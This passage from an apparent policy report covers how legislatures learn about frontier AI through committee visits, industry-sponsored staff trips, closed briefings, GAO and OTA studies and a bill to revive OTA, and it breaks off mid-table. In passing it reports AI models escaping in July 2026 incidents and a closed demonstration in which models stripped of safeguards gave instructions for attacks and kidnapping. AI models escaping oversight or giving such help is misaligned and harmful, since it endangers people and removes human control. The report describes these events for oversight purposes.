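Three or four members from different parties are enough for a visit, with a clerk to take notes and a technical adviser. The company will probably offer its policy staff, but the committee should also ask to meet the people who run safety tests, the security engineers who respond to alerts and the executive who approves releases. It can ask to meet some of them without policy staff in the room, though they may still be guarded.

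There are three things worth asking to see:

- **A live test.** On the day, the adviser picks a few tasks at random from the company's own test set, and staff run them on a released model. The company can't rehearse for a random choice, but it still controls the model and the computer, so this is a much weaker check than testing by an independent evaluator.
- **The incident log.** The visitors choose a week and ask staff to open the log for it. They could also watch staff search old test records for escapes. Anthropic's own search took about a day, so staff could demonstrate part of one in an afternoon.
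- **The release decision for one model.** The visitors ask for the test results, any written objections and the name of the person who decided. GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good choice at OpenAI, because the company has already told British MPs that it scrapped the release.

The company may refuse a visit, a demonstration or a private briefing, and the committee should record the refusal and the reason. The legislature should pay for the trip, and the committee should publish a note within about a month.

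### What European missions recorded

European Parliament committees have been travelling to California for years. In May 2022, Silicon Republic reported that eight members of the internal market committee had discussed the EU's new digital laws with Google, Meta, Apple and others that month. The legal affairs committee went in June 2023, and its discussions included AI rules, according to Table.Media's *Breton promotes European way of AI in California* (2023).

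The European Parliament's trade committee published an unusually full account of its own trip that autumn, *Raport de misiune în urma delegației ad-hoc la San Francisco* (2023). Five members from three political groups held about a dozen meetings in three days. They toured Tesla's factory and spent two hours at Apple and two at Nvidia. They also met Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, and unionised researchers at Berkeley.

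The report, dated four weeks after the trip, would be a good model for other committees. It contains an hourly timetable, the job titles of the company staff, the arguments the members made and a list of follow-up work. The committee had already arranged to meet someone who had been unavailable during the visit.

On AI safety, the report found that the people the members met generally accepted that voluntary codes of conduct would not be enough, but it does not attribute this view to anyone. The view would have been a significant concession from Nvidia's head of technology policy but much less surprising from a union researcher. The Parliament had already voted for binding AI rules that June, so the visit probably changed little. None of the companies on the timetable was a frontier AI developer.

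Even less information is available about later trips. In spring 2024, a group that included Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, and staff from two foundations visited the California Chamber of Commerce, according to CalChamber (2024). The Parliament's economic affairs committee planned a July 2025 trip about mergers, venture capital and public financing (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Week Ahead 21* (2025)).

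The European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, spent three days in San Francisco in May 2026. The EU diplomatic service's account, *President of the European Parliament Roberta Metsola in San Francisco* (EEAS, 2026), mentions senior executives from major technology companies but does not name the companies. The account is mostly about helping European firms grow.

That month, officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, planned to ask Anthropic what its Mythos model could do and to request access to it for the EU, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

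The UK House of Lords committee that questioned Meta and Microsoft in 2023 also visited Google during its inquiry. British committees usually mention such visits in their reports. The Business and Trade Committee has published a count of its own visits, which shows that members made an effort but doesn't show what they learned.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) meet technology companies far more often at home than on visits abroad. American technology companies held 699 declared meetings with 243 MEPs after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*. A committee can therefore learn a company's opinions without flying to California, and the trip makes sense only if members ask to see something that the company can't bring to Brussels.

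### Visits by members of Congress

In May 2026 Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, the House Democrats who co-chair their party's commission on AI, made a two-day fact-finding trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026) mentions a national laboratory, Stanford and a community college. It also mentions meetings with companies and startup founders, but does not name them.

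Gottheimer said the group came back with a clearer idea of what a federal AI law should look like. The release does not describe that idea, so nobody outside the group can connect the trip to a later proposal. A one-page list of the companies, the questions and anything that changed a member's mind would have made that possible.

### Sponsored trips for congressional staff

Congressional aides do much of the work on bills, and outside groups often pay for their visits to technology companies. The House requires travellers to file detailed records of these trips.

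In June 2025 a nonprofit called the Innovative Future Collective took aides to San Francisco. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Invitee List* has 28 names, including staff of the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader, and some White House and Federal Trade Commission officials. The stated reason for every invitation was that the person's duties "encompass AI topics".

The attached agenda covers nearly 13 hours of talks, tours and working meals. The aides were to visit a drone company, a Stanford laboratory and a hospital, and hear a lecture by Sam Altman. The programme included more than sales pitches, since the speaker at one dinner was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

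Anthropic had 90 minutes for a session described only as a "demonstration of AI technology". The organisers planned both dinners almost to the minute, and the file lists the cost of the first as $62 a head. They named no presenter, model or topic for the demonstration, and the file does not record what Anthropic showed its guests.

*AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of the sponsor's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six lobbied for AI interests such as OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

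Other sponsors have similar connections. Center Forward, which took aides to technology and drug companies in August 2026, gets part of its money from companies on the itinerary, according to *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs* (Shaw, 2026). Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) found that watchdog groups were typically missing from the agendas of trips in summer 2025.

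The sponsor of a trip also chooses the question it addresses. Software.org, a foundation linked to the software industry's trade association, built a three-day San Francisco trip around how policymakers can "enable innovation and adoption" while ensuring responsible development (*Connecting the Dots*). That is a reasonable question, but a worried legislator might have started by asking whether some systems should be deployed at all.

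#### Did a trip to Austin influence a bill?

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides included lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of Representatives Lieu and Foushee. Four days after they returned, two House members published a 269-page draft AI bill that would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the association had lobbied for a federal law overriding state rules and that it welcomed the draft.

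The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the bill, although it looks bad. A 269-page bill could hardly be written in four days, so most of the text was presumably finished before the aides left. The draft would also require outside safety audits twice a year, whereas the association had lobbied for voluntary standards. The trip may matter more for the revisions, since some of the aides work for the subcommittee that would make them.

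#### The rules on privately paid travel

The forms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* set out the main rules for members and staff:

- The traveller applies to the House Ethics Committee at least 30 days ahead and needs its approval before leaving.
- The sponsor supplies an hourly agenda and explains why it invited each person.
- A registered lobbyist or foreign agent may not pay for any of the trip or accompany the travellers.
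- A sponsor that employs lobbyists can normally offer only a one-day event, with one night's lodging, or two if it explains why.
- The traveller files the costs and paperwork for publication within 15 days of returning.

Universities are exempt from the limits on sponsors that employ lobbyists and from the ban on lobbyists coming along.

A large AI company with its own lobbyists would therefore struggle to sponsor a three-day tour, but a nonprofit that employs no lobbyists can sponsor one and take the aides to the same company. The form covers lobbyists whom the sponsor employs or retains, which presumably leaves out a volunteer adviser who lobbies for somebody else. It also covers money given to finance the trip, so a company's general donation to the nonprofit may not count. Travellers must, however, say whether they know of any lobbyists who helped plan the trip.

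The committee can be lenient about deadlines. In February 2025 it approved one aide's late request the day before he left for a Miami retreat run by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, but warned him that it would refuse another late request. The sessions on one day of the retreat were titled "Addressing the Opponents". He had to describe the events he attended after the trip, and a one-sentence description was enough to meet this requirement.

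To address that last problem, the House could add two questions to the form: "What did each company show you?" and "What did you ask that it did not answer?" A stricter lobbying rule would not fix the problem.

#### Paying for independence

Stanford University ran a boot camp on AI for congressional staff in August 2023. Academics taught most of the first day's sessions, which covered how models work and how governments might regulate them, but a senior Google executive joined the keynote. Flights, local transport, three nights' lodging and meals cost $1,850.61 per person, according to the file at the U.S. House of Representatives (2023).

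At those prices, Congress could send ten aides to California for about $18,500, far less than the companies spend on lobbying. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts 2025 lobbying spending at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Committees could easily pay for their own visits and set their own agendas.

### The House Homeland Security Committee's closed sessions

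In 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees much of the federal government's work on cybersecurity, met privately with frontier AI developers several times. The table shows what became public about these meetings.

| Date (2026) | Session | Who presented | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Closed briefing for members | Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | Topics and tone, from unnamed sources |
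| 22 April | Closed demonstration of models without safeguards | Government-backed researchers | Members' reactions and some of the research |
| 23 April | Two classified briefings for staff | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Topics, from an aide and the companies |
| May | Closed demonstration of Mythos | Anthropic executives | Summaries from an aide and another unnamed person |
| 4 June | Public hearing under oath | Google, an industry body, a startup and a civil liberties group | Full transcript |

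The March briefing shows how private access can weaken public hearings. The companies had arranged for lower-level executives to testify publicly while their leaders attended mostly closed roundtables later, according to Briefly's *Anthropic meets with House Homeland Security behind closed doors*. A committee spokesperson said the roundtables were private "to allow for more substantive discussions". That may be true, but closed sessions also keep what the leaders say off the public record.

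Clark and the members mainly discussed export controls and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, but the dispute came up only in passing, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper summarising an American report.

The April briefings covered the companies' new models for finding security flaws and White House accusations that China was copying American AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week. The committees cannot tell whether they all received the same information unless they compare notes.

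#### Watching Mythos work

In May, Anthropic's executives gave members a live demonstration of how Mythos finds flaws in software. The company had withheld the model from general release because of its capabilities. Members also asked about safeguards, Chinese access to chips and water systems that can't afford good security, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026).

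A committee aide said afterwards that the session had reinforced how urgently federal agencies needed access to the most advanced American models. Anthropic sells such models, so it would benefit if agencies acted on that view. The aide may still be right, since the federal cybersecurity agency reportedly lacked full access to Mythos, but a seller's demonstration is a poor basis for deciding what the government should buy.

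General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency, briefed the two senators who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee about Mythos. His agency reportedly had access to the model, so he could describe it as a user, without Anthropic's commercial interest.

The House demonstration led to more scrutiny. CyberScoop reported that the cybersecurity subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, planned a hearing and that Democrats wanted a classified briefing. The subcommittee held a public hearing on AI security on 4 June, with no witness from Anthropic or OpenAI.

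At that hearing, Jack Cable, who runs a software security startup, testified that only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos had been fixed. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that the newest models' hacking skills matched forecasts made more than a year earlier (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). A live demonstration can prove that a model can do something, but members need testimony like this to judge how much it matters and whether they should have expected it.

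The committee had good relations with the companies but got no early warning from them of the July incidents. On 3 August Ogles and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, wrote to Altman to ask for a briefing on how OpenAI's models had escaped and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Ramirez later called for open hearings under oath, which is compatible with this request because a briefing can help members prepare better questions for a public hearing.

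### The demonstration of models without safeguards

The session on 22 April was open to every member of the House but closed to the public. Researchers from a counterterrorism centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security let members type questions into models whose safeguards had been removed, and hid the models' names. In the centre's own research, a model with safeguards refused to help plan an attack, while one without them gave instructions.

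Members left the demonstration alarmed. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said that one model took less than three seconds to give him instructions for kidnapping a member of Congress. Ogles was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that "guardrails need to be attached". Axios reported that members felt a new urgency about regulating AI.

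The session's strengths were that the researchers had no product to sell, members could ask their own questions, and reporters received some of the research. It probably taught members more about misuse in an afternoon than a long report would have.

But members may have drawn a slightly wrong lesson. Companies run models such as Claude and ChatGPT on their own computers, where outsiders can't simply delete the safeguards, but anyone can alter a model they have downloaded. A law requiring developers to build in safeguards would help with models that companies run themselves but would do little about altered copies of downloaded ones. The researchers avoided advertising dangerous tools by hiding the names, but this also meant that members couldn't tell which developers to question.

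Members could see that the models answered quickly, but most could not judge whether the instructions would work. The researchers could have had an expert grade the answers and shown how much the answers added to what an ordinary web search would find. They could also have given members the grades without publishing the answers.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023

The Senate held private meetings on a much larger scale in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December, with more than 150 participants in total. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders.

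Schumer argued that senators needed to learn quickly and that ordinary hearings would take too long. Executives and their critics were also in the same room, so each side heard the other's claims and could reply. Cameras were kept out, which removed one reason to make speeches.

Critics objected that senators at the first forum had to submit their questions in writing. Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren complained about letting technology billionaires address the Senate in private. Nobody could check exactly what the executives had said, although many participants published written statements.

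In May 2024 the four organisers published a policy roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most regulatory questions to committees. Civil society groups complained that the roadmap favoured industry and published a rival report. Without transcripts, it is hard to tell which recommendations came from the forums and which the organisers already supported.

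### Candour, secrecy and capture

Secrecy is sometimes justified. Engineers can't discuss an unfixed software flaw in public without helping criminals exploit it. Legislators may also ask more basic questions when nobody is filming, and companies may admit to problems that their lawyers would keep out of a public hearing.

Other people can't use what a company says in a private briefing. A later committee can't quote it back, a rival can't dispute it and a journalist can't compare it with the company's marketing. A lie may also be harder to punish, because the false-statements law may not cover an informal briefing that isn't part of an inquiry.

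Private contact also increases the risk of capture, in which overseers gradually come to share the company's view, even without bribery. An aide who has had three pleasant visits to Anthropic and none to its critics will tend to see problems as Anthropic does, partly because its staff first explained the subject. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that legislators need somebody to help them understand "what they're not being told".

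Capture is hard to prove, since legislators may agree with a company simply because it is right. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Garbarino praised "productive partnerships" with industry after the April briefings, but his committee also held a public hearing. The draft bill included mandatory audits despite the aides' trip to Austin.

Committees can reduce the risk by hearing from a critic or competitor on the same subject within a couple of weeks of each private briefing. They can also keep a public list of these meetings. Members should probably want to know if their committee has met OpenAI six times in a year and independent evaluators once.

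### Protecting secrets without closing everything

Companies often ask for a whole meeting to be private when only a few answers are sensitive. The committee can ask in advance for a list of those answers, with a reason for each, and close the session only for those answers. The table gives some examples.

| Sensitive material | Why the committee should keep it back | What it can still publish |
|---|---|---|
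| A software flaw that nobody has fixed | Criminals could use it | How many flaws the company found, how many are fixed, and details after the repair |
| The security around an unreleased model | Thieves could look for gaps | Whether outsiders have tested it, when, and whether they got in |
| Training methods | Competitors could copy them | Which safety tests the company ran during training |
| Customers' names | Contracts may protect them | The number of customers in each industry |
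| Intelligence about foreign hackers | It could expose a source | A general conclusion agreed with the agency |

Classified information needs stricter handling than trade secrets. Only people with a security clearance can attend a classified briefing, and they can't share the details with colleagues who lack one. The committee should therefore ask the company and the government which points are classified, and hold a second, unclassified briefing on the rest.

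A formal closed hearing is usually better than an informal briefing. A US House committee has to vote in public before it closes a hearing, and a stenographer keeps a transcript that members can release later. The committees that interviewed Huang in private also released their transcript.

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the spy agencies, replaces secret passages in its published reports with asterisks, so readers can see where and how often material has been removed. A committee could do the same with a developer's evidence and set a date for reviewing each deletion, because many secrets lose their value within months.

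Even an informal briefing can leave a useful public note. For the Mythos demonstration, the committee could have published the following without revealing a single flaw:

- the date, the members present and the names and jobs of Anthropic's presenters;
- whether Anthropic chose the software that Mythos examined, and whether it had rehearsed;
- how many attempts Mythos made and how many succeeded;
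- the questions that Anthropic declined to answer, with its reasons;
- anything it promised to send later, with a deadline.

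## Producing studies inside the legislature

Legislatures can also have their own researchers study a subject. A study takes longer than a private briefing, but outside experts can check it before publication and anyone can use it afterwards.

### Four kinds of research body

A research service answers questions from members and their staff. The US Congressional Research Service (CRS) had about 600 staff in 2020, around 320 of them analysts and lawyers. In *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of a congressional agency that closed in 1995, CRS says most of its own analytical work takes hours, days or weeks, and its more complex reports take several months. The same history cites a former employee's complaint that CRS had weakened its analysis by moving from nonpartisan advice to neutrality. That would make CRS less useful on AI, where members often need to know which of two technical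 claims is right.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) does similar work for members of the European Parliament and also studies the likely effects of proposed EU laws. In September 2024 it published a study of a draft directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The study recommended extending the draft to general-purpose systems. Five months later the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft.

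An audit office checks how the government spends money and runs its programmes. GAO, which does this for the US Congress, has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to a private developer's. It therefore has much better evidence on how agencies use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) than on how OpenAI builds it. Government policy can also change during a study. GAO noted that the executive branch significantly revised its AI guidance in early 2025, while GAO was studying agencies' use.

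Technology assessment offices write studies of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is best known for short briefings that outside experts review. In Germany, a research institute in Karlsruhe runs the office, TAB, for the Bundestag. The European Parliament's STOA is a panel of members who choose the subjects and mostly commission outside researchers to write the studies.

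In France, members of parliament conduct the studies themselves. The science and technology office, OPECST, has 18 members from each chamber and appoints some of them to lead each study, hold hearings and sign the report. Three members from different parties led its study of generative AI, which a snap election interrupted in the summer of 2024. Their report, published that November, made 18 recommendations, five of them for the international AI summit that France hosted the following February.

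Politicians who write a study have to read the evidence, and they can argue for its conclusions in the chamber. They may also have positions to defend, so the other kinds of body usually keep members out of the drafting.

| Kind of body | Examples | Who writes | Usual time | Records it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research service | CRS, EPRS | Staff analysts, some contractors | Hours to weeks, or months for long reports | None from companies |
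| Audit office | GAO | Auditors and technical specialists | A few months to a year and a half | Federal agencies' records |
| Technology assessment office | POST, TAB, STOA | Staff or outside researchers | Months for a briefing, a year or more for a full study | None from companies |
| Committee of members | OPECST | Members, with staff | Often a year or more | State records, and more if the chamber grants it the powers of an inquiry |

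### How GAO studied generative AI

GAO has published a series of studies on generative AI. Two of them, from October 2024 and April 2025, together show each step of a technology assessment.

Democratic senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey asked for the October 2024 report. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, which helped because GAO gives committee leaders' requests priority over those of ordinary members.

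In February 2026, two Republican chairs on the House science committee, Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte, sent GAO a very short request to review all federal and state laws that govern AI or could apply to it. Their letter (House Science Committee, 2026) sets no deadline and doesn't name a bill that the review should inform. A deadline and a named bill would have helped GAO decide what to leave out.

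In its report for the senators, GAO covered only systems that generate text. It looked at developers' common safety practices, the weaknesses of their models, and how they collect and protect training data. It left social and environmental effects for a later report.

GAO's staff gathered evidence by interviewing eight companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. They also read technical papers and model cards, which are developers' published summaries of a model's abilities and limits.

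The companies readily told GAO that they ran standard tests, hired specialists to attack their own models, and monitored use after release. But they did not give GAO detailed information about their training data or show how they selected it, and they had not disclosed how much of it was copyrighted. GAO said that without those details it could not judge whether the selection process worked.

GAO also said that it had not evaluated how well the safety practices worked, so the report can't be cited as proof that they protect the public. It is a good guide to what developers said they were doing in 2024, and it includes some doubts from outside experts. One expert said that review teams may not examine all of a company's models.

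GAO cannot force a developer to hand over its training records, but if the developer refuses, a committee with subpoena power could use GAO's account of what was missing as a starting point for its own demands.

For the April 2025 report, GAO held a meeting of experts, interviewed officials, companies and academics, and attended AI conferences, according to 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*. Outside experts can point researchers to evidence they have missed, but they may also have ties to the companies, so the choice of experts matters.

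**Review.** GAO sent the October 2024 draft to selected specialists and incorporated their technical comments.

GAO's April 2025 report gave policymakers a list of options and the drawbacks of each. One was for developers to report their energy and water use. GAO warned that companies might consider the figures trade secrets, and that generative AI's share could be hard to separate from that of other computing. Another was to do nothing new. GAO did not say which option it preferred, because that choice belongs to elected members.

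GAO posts its studies free online and sends copies to the relevant committees. The October 2024 report took about four months, from June to October, but also drew on work that began in 2023. The April 2025 report took 17 months, starting in November 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a project database kept by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices.

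### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the product of the 17-month study, mainly found that people outside the companies could establish little about generative AI's effects on people and the environment. Developers generally did not report their energy and water use. Most outside estimates covered the electricity used and carbon emitted in training a model, and there was much less information on water. GAO listed five kinds of risk to people, including unsafe systems, but said it could not be definitive about them because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept key technical information private.

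This result is useful to a legislature deciding whether to require disclosure, but much less so for deciding what safety standard a model should meet.

GAO's short *Science & Tech Spotlight* on the misuse of generative AI (December 2025) concluded that no current system was immune, that defences needed constant and expensive upkeep, and that developers' incentives favoured performance over security. It ended with questions for policymakers, such as how auditing tools could help find weaknesses. GAO's undercover chatbot tests the following spring gave members evidence about named products, which the note could not.

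GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, gives analysts a four-step method for comparing America's AI industry with other countries', using measures of science, workforce, governance and the economy. It doesn't rank the countries, so a member who wanted to know whether the US was ahead of China would still need somebody to apply the method.

It is hard to trace a law to any of these three studies, because GAO offered options, questions and a method, and members can borrow ideas from these without citing them. The clearest link between one piece of in-house work and another is Babin and Obernolte's letter, which quotes a recommendation from the December 2024 report of a 24-member House task force. The task force had called for a study of existing AI laws, and the request to GAO followed 14 months later.

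### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

Congress once had an agency devoted solely to such studies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the OTA in 1972, largely because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. In 1963, one senator had complained that Congress had to judge scientific programmes on the advice of the scientists who had designed them and would spend the money. A legislator at a 2026 hearing could make the same complaint about relying on AI developers for advice.

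A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. The House and Senate took turns chairing it. Ten members of the public and the heads of GAO and CRS sat on a separate advisory council. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or for the senior minority member, and the board or the director could also start one.

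OTA's first budget, for 1974, was $2 million. By 1995 its budget was $21.3 million ($33.4 million in 2019 prices), and Congress allowed it up to 143 employees. It also hired many contractors because it couldn't afford permanent experts on every subject. CRS counts about 750 publications over the agency's life, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

#### What Congress did with its work

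OTA set out choices without recommending one. In 1980, for example, Congress was considering requiring manufacturers to put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. The manufacturers objected. OTA found that the markers could help investigators but raised real questions about safety and cost, according to The New Republic. Congress dropped the idea, as the industry wanted, but it had OTA's analysis and did not have to rely on the industry's claims.

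In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find the sources of leaks. OTA reported that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably tell lying from other causes of anxiety. Congress temporarily blocked the plan and later used the findings again when it restricted lie detector tests by private employers.

In a 1990 survey of congressional staff that The New Republic cites, half of respondents called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful". Three years later, a study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks with different political leanings, found that members of both parties considered the agency highly credible.

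#### The charge of slowness

Full assessments took one to two years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Participants at a 2018 Georgetown University workshop said they took 18 months or more, and attributed this to the studies' breadth and rigorous peer review. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided.

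OTA's supporters replied that the agency also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice, so committees could learn from its work before the final report came out. They added that a thorough report could stay useful for a long time. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, lawmakers turned to OTA's 1993 study of biological and other weapons, even though the agency had closed six years earlier.

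Both replies are fair, but they don't fully answer Walker, because a report that is useful eight years later can still be too late for the bill that prompted it. OTA also found it hard to please everyone on this point, since early critics complained that it wrote too many short papers and later ones that it spent too long on distant problems.

#### The charge of bias

The worst dispute was about President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the project. Experts from the project's office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned OTA's technical claims. Three outside analysts reviewed the work at the OTA director's request and praised it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence.

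Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had simply concluded the technology would not work as promised and reported that. He may well have been right about the physics, but choosing reviewers whom the other side already distrusted was a poor way to settle the argument.

Heritage did not want to close OTA. In the same paper, it praised the agency's independence and compared its quality controls with those of GAO. Other critics saw a structural cause for the mistrust, since Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's life. The two parties had equal seats on the board, but this could not fully make up for one party holding most of the committee chairs and so making most of the requests.

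#### Closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, said the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did good work but duplicated the work of the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to save about two-thirds of its budget and most of its jobs by moving them to CRS. His plan failed, and OTA stopped work in 1995.

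The duplication argument depended on the other agencies having room for more work. In October 1995 the head of GAO, Charles Bowsher, said that taking on more work was "not too feasible" while GAO faced severe cuts, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. GAO began its first technology assessment only after Congress funded a trial in 2001, and it had published 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 people and plans for up to 140.

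### The plan to bring it back: H.R. 10946

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could restart the agency by funding it. On 29 October 2026, Mark Takano, three other Democrats and one Republican, Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. Takano had introduced versions of the bill in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but none became law.

H.R. 10946 is partly a reply to the old complaints. MeriTalk describes these main changes:

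- Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 calendar days.
- The office would carry out horizon scanning, which means looking for technologies that may need Congress's attention before anyone asks about them.
- Scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutes could join for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.
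- The board would have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of full assessments requested by each party, and publish an annual count.

The 14-day rule would help ordinary members most, especially those in the minority. Under the 1972 law, they needed a committee chair or the board to start a study. With the 14-day rule, a member with a question about an AI bill could get an answer before the committee voted on it.

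Counting requests by party is an easy way to show that neither party controls the office, but it measures very little. Five small studies for Republicans and five large ones for Democrats would look balanced. The count could also encourage members to see a study as belonging to the party that requested it, when the most useful requests would come from both parties together.

The old law also lets a majority of the board subpoena witnesses and documents, which could help the office's researchers when a developer refuses to share information. But it forbids the office from running laboratories or test facilities. Unless Congress changes that clause, the office might have to pay someone else to test a model.

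#### The missing money

The bill doesn't specify any funding. According to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, the most recent funding request was for $6 million. The House approved that amount in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

Six million dollars is about 18% of OTA's last full budget in 2019 prices. At OTA's cost per employee, it would pay for roughly 25 people, and fewer at today's prices. If each of Congress's 535 voting members asked one question a year, and each answer took one employee the full two weeks, every employee would spend about 43 weeks of the year answering questions, with little time left for assessments or horizon scanning.

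Many answers would take less than two weeks and some members would never ask, but others would ask several times, and committees would have questions too. Congress would have to provide more money or let the office set priorities.

FedScoop noted that Congress had only about two months left to pass the bill when Takano introduced it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. The new Democratic majorities should help, but a new office will need Republican support to survive the next change of control.

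#### Building on GAO instead

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, published draft bills offering a cheaper alternative for strengthening Congress's own expertise. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team permanent and pay for more horizon scanning. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science and technology adviser.

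A study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended much the same combination in 2019. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, so Congress had fewer people to read what experts sent it. This is the best argument for an adviser as well as more research, because the relevant committee's staff might not have time to use a new office's reports on frontier AI, even if they were excellent.

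GAO already has staff, contacts and a good reputation, but its critics doubt that an organisation built around audits can do equally good work on values and future technologies. Its recent AI reports offer policy options, which answers one old criticism. However, no proposal for GAO includes a deadline as strict as Takano's 14 days.

### The timing problem

GAO's 17-month study shows how much frontier AI can advance during one research project. The table includes only the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic.

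| Date | Months into the study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 0 | GAO starts work. OpenAI's newest model is GPT-4 Turbo |
| March 2024 | 4 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 |
| May 2024 | 6 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| June 2024 | 7 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| September 2024 | 10 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers |
| February 2025 | 15 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
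| 16 April 2025 | 17 | OpenAI releases o3 |
| 22 April 2025 | 17 | GAO publishes its study |

OpenAI made four of these releases, about one every four months. At that rate, a developer would release three new models during a 12-month study and four or five during an 18-month study. If five developers released models equally often, researchers would have to follow 15 to 23 releases. By the time they had tested one model thoroughly, many of its users would have moved to another.

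The shorter study had the same problem. GAO's October 2024 report covered text generation, and it came out on the day Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. Models that act on computers caused the incidents of July 2026.

Research is only part of the delay. The House task force called for a review of AI laws in December 2024, but Babin and Obernolte's letter requesting one reached GAO in February 2026. They could have saved over a year by writing it as soon as the task force reported. If GAO takes 12 to 18 months from receiving the letter, it will publish between February and August 2027, which is 26 to 32 months after the task force identified the need. States will have passed many more AI laws by then.

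Companies' secrecy also causes delays. The April 2025 study gave carbon estimates for training Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Figures for newer OpenAI models would have been far more relevant, but OpenAI had not published them, so researchers could not have used them even if they had worked faster.

Some findings stay relevant for longer, however. GAO's complaint that developers withhold details of their training data appeared in October 2024 and again in April 2025, when MeriTalk quoted its warning that this hindered independent research. Questions about who is liable for harm, which agency has authority and what companies must disclose also outlast any single model. A year-long study makes sense for those questions, but it's a bad way to find out what the latest model can do.

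### Faster formats and what they give up

Legislatures can shorten the wait in three main ways.

| Format | Typical time | What members get | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
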